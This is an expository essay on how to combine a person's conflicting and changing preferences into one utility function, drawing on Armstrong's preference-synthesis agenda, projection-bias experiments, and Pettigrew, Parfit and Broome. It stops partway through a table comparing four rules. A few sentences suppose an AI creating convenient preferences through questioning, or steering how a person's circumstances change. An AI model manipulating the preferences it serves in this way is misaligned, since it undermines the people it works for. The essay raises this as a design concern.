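# Which of a person's preferences should count when they are combined into one utility function

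## What it means to build one utility function for one person

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that outcomes a person prefers get higher numbers. Economists and decision theorists use these functions to calculate with people's preferences. Writing one would be laborious but straightforward for a person whose preferences never changed or conflicted. But real people change their minds, want incompatible things at once, and judge differently after they have had time to think, so anyone writing a single function for a real person has to choose among several versions of what that person wants.

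Suppose that after breakfast Anna wants to lose weight, but at nine in the evening she wants a second slice of cake. At twenty she wanted to live abroad permanently, but at forty she wants to live near her parents. When a stranger asks her for a donation, she prefers to keep her money, but the few times she has thought about poverty for a whole afternoon, she has preferred to give away a tenth of her income. To build one utility function for Anna, we have to decide which of these preferences it should represent and, if several, how much weight to give each.

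Philosophers face this question when they ask what makes a life go well, or what a prudent person owes to her own future. Economists face it when they judge whether a policy leaves someone better off. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, faced it between 2017 and 2019, when he tried to specify how an artificial intelligence (AI) could work out one person's preferences and follow them.

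Here, "self" means Anna during a period in which her preferences stay the same. The term implies nothing about personal identity. Anna is the same woman at twenty and at forty, but she counts as two selves because her preferences have changed.

### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

A preference is a comparison in which Anna ranks one option or outcome above another. The ranking is her own, so it can differ from what is good for her or good in general, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) states explicitly. Earlier economists understood utility as pleasure and derived preferences from it. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, so he started from preferences and derived utility from them. Economists have mostly done the same since. So if Anna's utility function gives cake a higher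 number than no cake, she prefers the cake, but she may not enjoy it.

A utility function can represent Anna's preferences over a finite set of options if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, she likes one at least as much as the other. They are transitive if, whenever she likes B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, she also likes C at least as much as A. A function *u* represents her preferences if *u*(A) ≤ *u*(B) exactly when she likes B at least as much as A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states the theorem in this form. Anna can have one such function after breakfast and another at nine in the evening. But if she prefers cake at one of those times and no cake at the other, no single function can represent both rankings, because it would have to give cake both a higher and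 a lower number than no cake.

A function of this kind is ordinal, which means its numbers record only the order of the options. Averaging these numbers is therefore useless. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if 5 is the highest number in the ranking, changing it to 10 keeps the order the same and raises the second gamble's average to 5, which makes the second look better.

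A cardinal utility function also records how far apart the options are, and we usually construct one by asking about lotteries. Suppose a person likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities, and adjust the odds until they do not mind which they get. If they are indifferent when the lottery gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets ¾.

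The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5 instead, Bangkok gets 4. Each new number is four times the old one plus one, and the new numbers represent the same preferences equally well. In general, multiplying a cardinal function by any positive number and adding any constant doesn't change what it represents, so a person's utility scale has no natural zero or unit. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is the same kind of change.

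This freedom causes trouble when two scales are combined. Two people can give identical answers about every lottery even if one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other sees it only as the least bad option. The same problem arises between one person's selves at different ages. Suppose Anna at twenty assigns 1 to living abroad and 0 to living near her parents, and Anna at forty assigns the reverse. Adding their numbers produces a tie. Multiplying the older self's numbers by ten doesn't change her preferences, but living near her parents then wins by ten to one. The lottery method doesn't determine which scaling is right.

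### Armstrong's project

Anna's preferences must be identified before anyone can combine them. Armstrong's project starts from the conviction that observing her choices is not enough to do this, whereas the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices and leave out mental states. If Anna eats the cake, she may prefer cake to slimness and have acted on that preference, or she may prefer slimness and have acted badly on it. Her behaviour fits both explanations. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and his co-author generalised the point. An observer cannot infer either an agent's preferences or its degree of rationality from behaviour without assuming something about the other. Choosing the simplest explanation, the "Occam's razor" of the title, does not solve this problem.

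In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong assumed that people's preferences are in their internal models of the world, the small mental pictures in which they imagine a situation and judge it good, bad or embarrassing. People lie about what they want and fail to act on it. When they know they are lying, what they say differs from what they are modelling, and Armstrong takes the model as the better guide to what they want.

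Armstrong's basic unit is the partial preference, which exists in a person's mental model and compares situations along one dimension, other things equal. For example, someone going to the cinema would like a friend to come along. The model contains the film, the person and the friend's presence or absence, and almost nothing else affects the judgement. *Partial preferences and models*, a short post that Armstrong wrote as groundwork, gives a more formal version. It divides the variables that describe the world into foreground variables *y*, which the person is thinking about, and background variables *z*, which they are not. A person has a partial preference for *y*⁺ over *y*⁻ if, for every *z* in the ordinary range, *y*⁺ together with *z* makes a better world than *y*⁻ together with *z*. When Armstrong wonders whether to walk or run home, the foreground includes tiredness and how running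 would look, while the background includes Sweden's GDP and the position of the Voyager 2 spacecraft. The definition covers only ordinary backgrounds because an unusual one, such as a spacecraft about to land on him, would affect whether he walks or runs. He later replaced this formalism with a more general one, an ordering that may leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, though he thought the new one was a less intuitive picture of how people model things.

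This account explains how Anna can want both the cake and the weight loss. In her evening model, the cake is in the foreground and her weight is part of the background. After breakfast, the two are reversed.

Some judgements come from more than one model. In *simple and composite partial preferences*, Armstrong imagines ten firefighters who could enter the burning cathedral of Notre-Dame to save a relic, with a 10% chance that all of them die. Most people would have to reason through several partial preferences, about lives, duty and sacred objects, to decide whether the firefighters should go in. Armstrong calls the result composite. It already includes some of the person's own weighing, so anyone who uses it as an input to the utility function also accepts how that person weighs preferences.

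The second half of the project, which Armstrong published as a research agenda in June 2019, combines a person's partial preferences. It collects those the person has at or very near a time *t*, or would form then in answer to a short imagined question, and extends them to situations the person never considered. By default, it combines most of them in a weighted sum. The person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how much each should count, can then change this default. Armstrong gives an example that fits Anna well. The default gives the wish to be thin no automatic priority over the wish for a delicious piece of cake, but many people want their long-term preferences to take priority more often, which gives the wish to be thin more weight. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic critique, describes the end product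 as a utility function over world-histories, meaning whole courses of events. Armstrong tried the procedure on a simple invented agent in *Full toy model for preference learning*, and he came to suspect that there was a cleaner way to combine partial preferences than the one in the agenda.

Fixing *t* limits which preferences count. If Anna is forty at *t*, the wishes she had at twenty enter the function only to the extent that she still has them at forty or cares that she once did.

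Armstrong says that he constructs this function, and that there is no finished one inside the person for him to discover. People have conflicting preferences and conflicting meta-preferences, and the order in which they learn things can change which preferences they end up with. Any method of producing one function must therefore make choices that the person's mind does not determine, and he prefers to write those choices down where others can dispute them. On a later podcast, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he said more bluntly that there is no true essence of human value to get to. Someone who believes that Anna does have one true ranking beneath her conflicting preferences will think he gives up looking for it too early. He replies that theories that posit such a ranking offer no effective method of finding it, and he thinks it dangerous to build an AI on the assumption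 that one exists.

If there is no original utility function, nobody can check the construction against it, and two builders could produce different functions for Anna without either having made a mistake. Armstrong asks only that the result be adequate, meaning that it avoids disasters and does not strongly contradict what the person wanted at the start. He gives the person no veto, because some of her preferences will rest on false beliefs. He also told the Future of Life Institute that if a small change in the procedure led to a disastrous function, the whole approach would have failed. Many quite different functions for Anna would pass this test.

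Armstrong later studied concept extrapolation, the problem of extending a concept sensibly to situations where the features that used to define it no longer occur together. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applies an algorithm based on this idea to a simple video game in which an AI agent easily learns the wrong goal from its training.

### Four defects of human values

For Armstrong, much of a person's utility function has to be constructed because human values have four defects, which he described in *Defining the ways human values are messy* (2018). Values are contradictory when a person holds firm opinions that conflict, as when someone enjoys food and wants to get thin, or respects human rights and also wants to reduce harm in a case where respecting a right does more harm. They are underdefined when a person has no strong opinion and the answer depends on the wording,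 for instance on whether the question mentions lives saved or deaths. They are changeable because they shift, often predictably, with social pressure, a new role in life or new information, and he suspects that people fail to notice most of these shifts in themselves. They are manipulable because a capable human, or an advanced AI, could exploit the weaknesses of human thinking to push them in a chosen direction.

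Preferences can be underdefined even when the feelings behind them are strong, although the 2018 definition suggests otherwise. Armstrong's slides *“Generalised” models* give the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Such a person could feel all three loyalties strongly and never have to rank them. When Yugoslavia broke up, those earlier feelings did not determine which loyalty came first.

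A commenter on the 2018 post, zulupineapple, doubted that all this amounted to a mess. A person's preferences about food could be a balance between liking to eat and wanting to be thin, and "changeable" could mean only that preferences depend on context. Armstrong replied that people also change their values in response to experience or social pressure. The commenter answered that someone who valued food over weight, grew fat, fell ill and then reversed the ranking has done what a perfectly rational learner would do.

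The commenter has the stronger argument on that example. The person learned what overeating leads to, but their ranking of fully described outcomes (this much pleasure, this much illness) need not have changed. Changes caused by social pressure are harder to explain as the result of new information. Someone who comes to despise a kind of music because her friends do may have learned nothing new about the music. The commenter classified such cases as "underdefined" and "manipulable", but those labels don't resolve the difficulty.

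By 2019 Armstrong thought that underdefined values were the hard problem and that the other three defects were relatively easy to deal with. His example was a dubious politician who wins an election and begins to govern in an authoritarian way. Citizens think people should resist tyranny but put up with the results of the normal democratic process. This case has features of both, and many citizens have no preference about it yet.

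How serious that is depends on what would happen if the person thought further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a person's ranking that can close in exactly one way, gaps that can close in several ways, and gaps that cannot close at all. Someone choosing between the destruction of the pyramids and the extinction of the giant panda may have a gap of the last kind. Zulupineapple expected most gaps to close in one way, and thought that a person who could live for a while in each of two alternative realities would come back with a much firmer preference between them. Armstrong expects that many gaps could close in several ways, depending on what the person happens to hear first. Neither offered much evidence. The effect of wording on people's answers is compatible with both views, since a person with a settled preference might still answer carelessly.

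### What has to be decided, and for whom

Someone who builds a utility function for Anna has to decide which of her preferences to include and how much each one counts. The builder might include her evening craving or leave it out as a passing mood, and might include the wishes she had at twenty or leave them out because they belonged to an earlier self. Two builders who both include the craving could still build very different functions if one counts it as much as her wish to lose weight and the other counts it a hundredth as much.

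We also have to ask whether these decisions should be made by the builder, by Anna through her own meta-preferences, or by a better-informed version of Anna. As designer, Armstrong sets the defaults by including what he finds in Anna's mental models around *t* and weighting it by its intensity, and he lets her meta-preferences adjust the outcome.

Combining Anna's preferences with her neighbours' is a separate task, which Armstrong treats separately in *Combining individual preference utility functions*. He assumes that each person's function is already finished and asks how to merge the functions of a whole population. One could weight each function by some measure of intensity and add them up. He sees arguments against this, including one based on the fact that many people have preferences about what others do or experience, such as a wish to spread their religion.

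A person who wants both to eat cake and to be slim can consider the two desires together and name a trade she would accept, which gives an exchange rate between them. Nobody can do the same for Anna and her neighbour. Anna at twenty and Anna at forty are an intermediate case. They share one life, and the older self remembers the younger, but no one ever holds both rankings at the same time. No choice between lotteries can therefore reveal how strongly the younger self wanted to live abroad compared with how strongly the older wants to be near her parents. The older Anna may well have an opinion about that, but she is one of the two parties being compared.

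## Preferences that depend on circumstances

Many changes in what a person wants don't require weighing one preference against another, because the person wants different things in different circumstances. Armstrong's example is someone who prefers apples during the week and oranges at weekends. Anna at twenty and Anna at forty, however, disagree about where she should live, so a builder who wants one utility function has to weigh their preferences against each other.

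Suppose Anna prefers apples on weekdays and oranges at weekends. If the outcomes are just fruits, she needs two utility functions. On weekdays an apple gets 1 and an orange gets 0, and at weekends these values are reversed. A builder who averaged the two functions, weighted by the number of days, would give apples 5/7 and oranges 2/7, and would serve her an apple every day, even at weekends. If each outcome is instead a fruit and a day, she needs only one function, which gives 1 to a weekday apple or a weekend orange and 0 to a weekday orange or a weekend apple. A builder who follows it would serve her the fruit she prefers every day.

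This works because weekday Anna and weekend Anna agree about the fuller outcomes. If we ask her on Tuesday what she wants to eat on Saturday, she chooses an orange. But after breakfast she does not want to eat cake at nine in the evening, and at nine she does. Both preferences are about cake at nine, so adding the time to the outcome doesn't remove the conflict.

Anna's daily choices don't show how much a weekend orange matters to her compared with a weekday apple. But she can think about both days at once, so the builder can ask her.

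Armstrong adds that he might prefer an orange if, and only if, he has been eating apples all week. To account for this kind of boredom, the builder needs to know what he has eaten as well as what day it is. Suppose a first apple is worth 3 to Anna and a first orange is worth 2, and that a fruit's value drops by 1 for each consecutive day she has just eaten it. Six apples in a row are then worth 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 − 1 − 2 = 3. Alternating apples and oranges for six days is worth 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 15. An apple on Thursday has no fixed value, since it is worth 3 after an orange and 0 after three apples. The function therefore has to assign numbers to whole histories. Armstrong's research agenda allows for this, because people have many preferences that refer to the past, such as the wish not to speak ill of the dead.

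The number of possible histories grows quickly, however. With two fruits, there are two possible outcomes for one day, 128 histories for a week and more than a billion for thirty days. Nobody can ask Anna about all of them, so the builder has to work from a limited number of her judgements, some of which may be wrong.

### One-step hypotheticals

At any moment a person is thinking about very few of her preferences. Armstrong observes in *One-step hypothetical preferences* that while he writes he is trying to explain his ideas, and is not thinking about his politics or his taste in music, although he could answer at once if someone asked. He proposes to reach these preferences through what he calls one-step hypotheticals. These are short imagined events, such as a friend's question, an email or something on a background television, that would make the person picture a situation and judge it,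 aloud or silently. Her judgement compares two sets of imagined states, and Armstrong represents it by a number whose sign shows which set she prefers and whose size shows how strongly.

There are far too many of these questions to ask Anna, so the AI would estimate how she would react to each one if it were the first she met within a short period, such as a week. Armstrong insists on the first reaction because questions change people. The longer a questioner talks to Anna, the more easily it can create preferences that she did not have, and an AI that will maximise her utility function has an incentive to create convenient ones. *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a person whose attitude to the violin would change after one or two questions, which would taint any later answers. A commenter, tailcalled, asked whether the original answers might be the tainted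 ones. People do often judge better when they have thought for longer, but Armstrong wants a record of the person before a questioner has influenced her.

One-step hypotheticals can also raise matters the person has never considered, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a tribe of them today. Armstrong expects answers to such questions to vary with the wording and the moment, and so to contradict one another more often than answers to everyday questions do, but he doesn't expect them to be random.

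He also describes a case that the method gets wrong. Anna wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but today she falsely believes that she will want apples tomorrow. When she is asked about tomorrow's fruit, she imagines enjoying an apple. The one-step hypothetical accurately reveals her judgement, but the judgement is mistaken. Her function ranks tomorrow's apple above tomorrow's orange, so an AI that follows it will give her an apple when she wants an orange. Asking her again today in different words is unlikely to help, because she will rely on the same false belief.

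Armstrong takes this as a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time instead of at a single moment *t*. If the period lasts a week, the AI can also estimate how Anna would answer a question tomorrow, when she would choose the orange. It then has two judgements about the same fruit on the same day, and it needs a rule that favours the later one. Some mistakes take years to discover, and a period that long would include the changes of preference that Armstrong fixed *t* to exclude.

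He sees another solution in theory. Anna may have a meta-preference, such as a wish to follow her different tastes at different times, that gives the right answer even at a single moment. One reader replied that the wish to follow one's own unexplained whims seems very common and strong, and that nobody had modelled it well.

### How well people predict their own tastes

Hunger is a good test of whether people make Anna's mistake, because it comes and goes within hours and everyone has experienced it. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam, including banks, insurance companies and a hospital. They asked each person, either right after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry, which snack they would like in a week. They promised to deliver it at one of the same two times of day, which made four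 groups of 50. The healthy snacks were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were Mars bars, Snickers bars, crisps and borrelnoten, a salty Dutch snack.

The percentages who chose an unhealthy snack a week ahead were as follows.

| | Hungry at delivery | Just fed at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Just fed when choosing | 56% | 26% |

People took their future hunger into account when choosing snacks for delivery a week later. Those who would be hungry at delivery chose unhealthy snacks more often than those who would be well fed, by 36 percentage points if they were hungry when they chose and by 30 if they had just eaten. But people also chose unhealthy snacks more often when they were hungry at the time of choosing, by 22 points if they would be hungry at delivery and by 16 if they would be well fed, even though their current hunger would not affect what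 they wanted a week later.

A week later, the researchers let everyone choose again, without mentioning the first choice. Among those who had chosen fruit, 82% of the people who were now hungry and between 62% and 69% of those who had just eaten switched to an unhealthy snack. No more than 8% of any group switched from an unhealthy snack to fruit. These rates imply that about half of the participants chose an unhealthy snack in advance and more than four-fifths took one on the day.

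Mistaken predictions cannot explain all of that switching. People who were hungry on both occasions could tell how hungry they would be from how they felt when they first chose, yet most of those who had chosen fruit still changed their minds. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such people know how strong the desire is, but they demand more self-control from their future selves than they do from themselves now.

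A standard economic model of impatience produces the same reversal, even when the person makes no mistake about her tastes. In its simplest form, the model multiplies all future benefits by a fraction β. Suppose β is ½, and fruit gives Anna a benefit of 25 when she eats it and 200 afterwards, through better health, while chocolate gives her 100 when she eats it and 100 afterwards. A week ahead, all the benefits lie in the future, so fruit is worth ½ × 225 = 112.5 and chocolate ½ × 200 = 100, and she plans to eat fruit. At the moment of eating, fruit is worth 25 + ½ × 200 = 125 and chocolate 100 + ½ × 100 = 150, so she eats the chocolate.

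A builder should treat these two kinds of reversal differently. If Anna orders chocolate for next Tuesday only because she is hungry today, she has misjudged what she will want, and the builder can use Tuesday's preference instead. If she orders fruit because she wants to eat better, replacing her choice with Tuesday's craving would discard something she wants. The experiment separates the two by holding future hunger fixed and varying present hunger. That works for groups of fifty but can't show which kind of reversal a particular person has had.

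Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin call the mistaken kind projection bias, and they gave it a formula in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). People usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change, but they underestimate how far. Let *u*(*c*, *s*) be the utility a person gets from consuming *c* in state *s*, where the state could be hunger, addiction or mood. Someone now in state *s*′ who will later be in state *s* predicts

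(1 − α) *u*(*c*, *s*) + α *u*(*c*, *s*′).

The number α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the person predicts her future utility correctly, and at 1 she assumes that her tastes will not change.

The formula can produce Armstrong's problem case. Suppose an apple would give Anna 10 today and an orange 6, while tomorrow an apple will give her 4 and an orange 8. If α is 0.6, she predicts 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.6 for tomorrow's apple and 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 6 = 6.8 for tomorrow's orange, so she wrongly expects to prefer the apple. If α is 0.4, she predicts 6.4 for the apple and 7.2 for the orange. She now gets the order right, but she expects to prefer the orange by 0.8 when she will prefer it by 4. This smaller error still matters because Armstrong weights preferences by their strength. Anna's choice of fruit would not reveal it.

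We can roughly estimate α from the snack figures by treating the percentages as utilities. It is about 0.4 for people who had just eaten and were choosing for a time when they would be hungry, and about 0.3 for hungry people choosing for a time when they would be well fed.

Loewenstein and colleagues review the same pattern in other areas. In one experiment, people who owned a coffee mug asked $6.37 for it on average, while people without one offered $1.85. The experimenters then paid both groups for accurate guesses about what the other would say. Owners guessed that buyers would offer $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39, so each group expected a difference but underestimated it. People who were not patients expected life on dialysis to rate 0.39 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. Patients may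 read the scale differently, but a study that made the scale more precise found a larger gap. Noise may be an exception, since people expect to get used to it but tend to become more irritated.

The evidence on hunger is less settled than the 1998 experiment suggests. *The impact of hunger on indulgent food choices* (2024) describes the literature as mixed, since some studies find that hungry people choose more indulgent food and others find no effect. In the paper's own survey of 461 people, the link depended on how much people cared about eating healthily. These studies mostly concern what hungry people choose in general, so they are only indirect evidence on whether people assume they will be as hungry next week as they are today.

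Projection bias is an error only if the later taste is the right standard. Few people would dispute that standard for snacks, but it is less obviously right for dialysis. A healthy person who rates life on dialysis at 0.39 may have underestimated how well she would adapt, or she may care about things that patients have learned to do without. If the second explanation is right, the patients' rating of 0.56 doesn't show that hers is mistaken.

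### A fixed utility function beneath changing tastes

If Anna wanted the same thing throughout and only the means of getting it changed, we could always side with her later taste. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, calls this proposal the Unchanging Utility Solution. In his example, a friend offers on Monday to bring him a tub of ice cream on Friday. He enjoys lemon sorbet more than dark chocolate on Mondays, but dark chocolate more on Fridays, so he should ask for the chocolate. According to the proposal, his values do not change, because he values the pleasure of eating all week. Similarly, a traveller might prefer £10 to $10 on Monday, and $10 to £10 on Friday after the exchange rate has moved, but value purchasing power on both days.

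On this view, we calculate the utility of a whole life by measuring how much of what the person unchangingly values they get at each moment, then combining the results, for instance by adding them. Pettigrew applies this to Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a free trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip now, but he probably won't enjoy it at ninety. On this proposal, only the enjoyment he would have on the day counts, so he should keep his £50, and Pettigrew agrees. Pettigrew also tells of his brother, who saw no reason to learn to like broccoli, because then he would end up eating it, and he hated it. The joke is that his brother judges his future meals by his present taste.

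The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker went much further in 1977. Pettigrew notes that they tried to explain even addiction and the effects of advertising without assuming that people's basic tastes change.

The proposal is harder to apply when a person's values change, rather than just their taste in food. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri is choosing between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She currently values conformity a little more than self-direction, and the conservation job would suit her fairly well. She knows that police work would make her value conformity much more, and that it would then suit her slightly better than conservation would suit her now. Unlike the ice-cream eater, who values pleasure throughout, Aneri has no obvious value that stays the same. The best candidate is getting whatever she prefers or endorses at the time.

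Pettigrew accepts that this answer gives a usable rule, even though it looks like a trick because her preferences are what change. The rule is to score each moment by how well it satisfies the preferences she has at that moment. He rejects it because of what it recommends. Suppose conservation work would satisfy the preferences Aneri would have as a conservationist to degree 6 each year, and police work would satisfy those she would have as a police officer to degree 7. Under the rule, she should join the police, however alien her later values would be to her now. But someone who would accept any change of values for a slightly better fit can hardly be said to value anything.

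Chinara, another of his characters, wants to write a novel. While she is writing it, she will badly want to have written one, but she knows from other writers that the desire fades once the book is done. She never has what she wants at the time she wants it, so the rule counts the whole project as worthless to her. Pettigrew thinks, plausibly, that it can be perfectly rational for her to write the book. One could change the rule so that each of Chinara's selves scores her entire life instead of the present moment. The selves who are writing would then give a high score to a life that contains the finished novel. Pettigrew does not object to this version, but it treats her values as changing and adds up the conflicting scores, so it no longer relies on a fixed utility function.

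### Wanting something for later, and wanting it later

Erik and Chinara both have preferences that will lapse, but only Erik's seems safe to ignore afterwards. To see why, we need to distinguish several ways a preference can involve a later time. On Tuesday, Anna prefers to have an orange on Saturday, which the philosopher R. M. Hare called a now-for-then preference. On Saturday, she prefers to have an orange that day, which he called a then-for-then preference. The two agree here, but they conflict in Armstrong's problem case, because today she wants an apple for tomorrow and tomorrow she will want an orange.

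Some now-for-then preferences also depend on whether the person still has them when the time comes. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a person who wants to swim when the moon rises, but only if he still wants to then. Parfit calls such a desire conditional on its own persistence. A utility function can represent it by giving a high number to swimming at moonrise if he still wants to swim, and no special value to swimming if he doesn't.

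Other desires contain no such condition. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, although he knows they will never meet again and his desire will not last. A function that represents this desire should give her success the same number whether or not he still cares. Many people also have desires about what will happen after they die. If they believe death will be the end of them, they can't want these things only on condition that they go on wanting them.

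Parfit suggests why desires differ in this way. When we want something because we expect it to satisfy us, getting it will do nothing for us once the desire has gone, so we naturally want it only if we will still want it when we get it. Erik wants to go to the theme park for the thrill, which he won't feel at ninety. Chinara wants her novel to be finished, and a finished novel will exist whether or not she still cares about it. The fixed-utility proposal therefore works for desires for experiences but not for many other desires.

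A builder can find out which kind of desire Anna has by asking whether she now wants something to happen even if she later stops wanting it. In Parfit's example, someone who has worked for fifty years to save Venice answers yes. The question makes a good one-step hypothetical because Anna can answer it from what she wants now, without predicting her later tastes, so projection bias is less likely to distort her answer.

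Not every later circumstance is as easy to describe as a change of appetite. Armstrong considers someone, X, who is not poor, and three statements about what X would want if they were:

- If X were poor, they would put spending ahead of saving.
- X says, "If I were poor, I would put saving ahead of spending."
- X says, "If I were poor, I would ask my personal accountant for the best plan for poor people."

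The remark about the accountant rests on a false picture of poverty, so Armstrong discounts it. X's wish to save is a real preference, but X holds it now, about a life X has never led, and we know it would change if X became poor. An AI that enforced it would hold a poor X to the opinions of a richer X. Using the preference X would have in poverty also has problems. X doesn't have that preference and may never have it, and there is no single such preference, because medical bills, alcoholism and a bad investment could each make X poor and leave X wanting different things. An AI with enough power could even choose how X became poor, and so choose the preference it would later have to satisfy.

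Armstrong does not choose between X's present judgement and the judgement X would make in poverty. He hopes that the synthesis will reach an acceptable outcome whichever one it gives priority to. He grants that people may rebel against the function an AI ascribes to them, and suggests that they might agree to freeze their preferences with some guidance from the AI. His hope is reasonable for fruit, where a mistake means one disappointing snack. It is harder to share for a poor person's savings, because the two judgements require opposite treatment of the same money. X may go hungry this month if the AI locks the money away, or have nothing next year if the AI releases it.

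Armstrong advises avoiding distant situations that are ambiguous. His example is a future in which lossy uploads, imperfect software copies of people, have replaced the originals. We could avoid that future because human flourishing may have disappeared entirely, without working out whether human preferences apply to such beings. He does not object to distance alone, since a world with spaceships and present-day morality raises no special difficulty, while a world with voluntary slaves does. In the research agenda, he gives ambiguous extreme situations a slight negative value that other considerations can outweigh.

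This makes sense when a person can choose whether the situation arises. But people become poor without choosing to, and an AI that serves them will then have to follow some preference about saving.

### Which differences belong in the outcome

So far, the builder has added the day, the history of past meals and whether a desire persists, and each addition removed an apparent conflict. But if the builder may add anything at all, every conflict disappears and looking for conflicts becomes pointless.

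Suppose Anna prefers cake to fruit, fruit to yoghurt and yoghurt to cake. These preferences are circular, so no utility function can represent them. Now let each outcome include the option Anna turned down, so that cake instead of fruit and cake instead of yoghurt are different outcomes. There are six such outcomes, and each appears in only one of her three comparisons. A utility function can now represent her preferences by giving 1 to each outcome she chose and 0 to each she rejected. The same method would make any pattern of choices look consistent. Such a function is useless for guidance because it only lists what she chose in each pair.

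A commenter on *One-step hypothetical preferences* noted that someone who prefers an apple to an orange today and the reverse tomorrow seems to break Armstrong's formal rules for judgements. One can always reply that the two days differ in some property the person had not noticed. The commenter accepted that reply for fruit, but was troubled by how easy it was to make, and wondered what else a builder might fail to notice. Armstrong answered that the reversal was just another conditional preference.

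John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. An orange after six apples differs in this way from an orange after none, because boredom is a good reason to prefer variety. Cake chosen over yoghurt does not normally differ in this way from cake chosen over fruit. If Anna has no good reason to care about the difference, whoever builds her utility function must treat both as the same outcome, and her preferences are circular again.

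The drawback of this restriction is that someone has to judge which differences are good reasons. Broome uses this to argue against what he calls moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. If coherence constrains preferences only after we have ruled some out as unreasonable, it cannot be the only test. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* defends the Humean view by arguing that standard decision theory assumes from the start that the description of a decision includes everything relevant to the person making it.

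That may be an adequate defence of decision theory, but a builder can't make the same assumption, because the builder has to write the description. The builder could let Anna decide, and count a difference only if she cares about it when she pictures both outcomes. This stays close to Armstrong's method and avoids a general theory of good reasons. It will sometimes go wrong, because Anna may not notice that she wants oranges only in hot weather, or may claim to care about a difference to excuse a whim. Under Broome's rule, the builder could reject the excuse, but could also overrule harmless preferences that Anna can't justify. Since the function is supposed to represent what Anna wants, her own view seems the better starting point, checked by the builder against her choices over time.

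Neither rule removes her disagreement about where to live. At twenty, Anna wanted to live abroad permanently. Suppose she wanted this even if she later changed her mind, so she would have said yes to Parfit's question. Her wish then covered the year she turns forty, but at forty she wants to spend that year near her parents. Both selves are ranking the same two outcomes, with the same parents, job offers and knowledge that the older Anna would rather be at home. A builder could remove the conflict formally by adding to each outcome the age at which Anna judges it. But she can live in only one place that year, and a function with a separate value for each age would not determine which.

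## Past, present and future preferences

If Anna wants something different at forty from what she wanted at twenty, whoever builds her utility function must decide whether a preference should count for less because she no longer holds it or does not hold it yet. This is hard to decide even when her preferences would have changed whatever she chose, because she grew older or lost interest.

Pettigrew describes several people whose preferences change over time. For years Blandine wanted to be a musician in a band, and she valued the emotional side of life above everything else. Two weeks ago her values flipped, and now she most wants to study particle physics. Some friends ask her to join their new band on the same day that a university offers her a place. Fernando's pension scheme offers to give 10% of his pension to effective charities once he retires, and he could not cancel the arrangement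 later. He likes the idea now, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Bill has been an atheist all his adult life, and has valued facing death without the comfort of religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest.

### Four rules

Suppose a person has one self for each year of life, each self gives a score to every life the person might lead, and the scores are comparable, which is a large assumption. A builder could then follow any of these rules:

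- **Present-only.** Rank the possible lives by the scores of the self who is deciding. Past and future preferences matter only if that self cares about them. Parfit calls views of this kind present-aim theories.
- **Equal times.** Add up the scores of all the person's past, present and future selves, giving each the same weight.
- **Concurrence.** Count a preference only if the person holds it at the time its object comes about.
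- **Distance.** Add up the scores of all the selves, but give the present self the greatest weight and other selves less the further they are from it, in time or in psychology.

Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, defends a view close to the equal-times rule. He imagines a man who achieves every goal he set himself in youth, and who in old age thinks those goals were worthless. Bricker thinks neither the young man's preferences nor the old man's settle whether the life was prudent. It would have been more prudent if the man could have satisfied both sets of preferences, and less prudent if he had satisfied neither. To judge the life, we need a single "timeless" ranking that combines the rankings he held at different times, and which may differ from all of them. Bricker leaves open whether it is rational to be prudent in this sense.

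Krister Bykvist has applied something like the concurrence rule to past preferences. According to Viganò's *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves* (2023), he thinks an earlier wish about the present should count only if the person's present preferences sustain it.

The rules give different answers in the three cases.

| | Blandine | Fernando | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-only | Physics | Charity | Priest |
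| Equal times | Probably physics | Probably charity | No priest |
| Concurrence | Physics | Children | Priest |
| Distance | Depends on the measure | Charity, if his retired self has a low enough weight | Depends on the measure |

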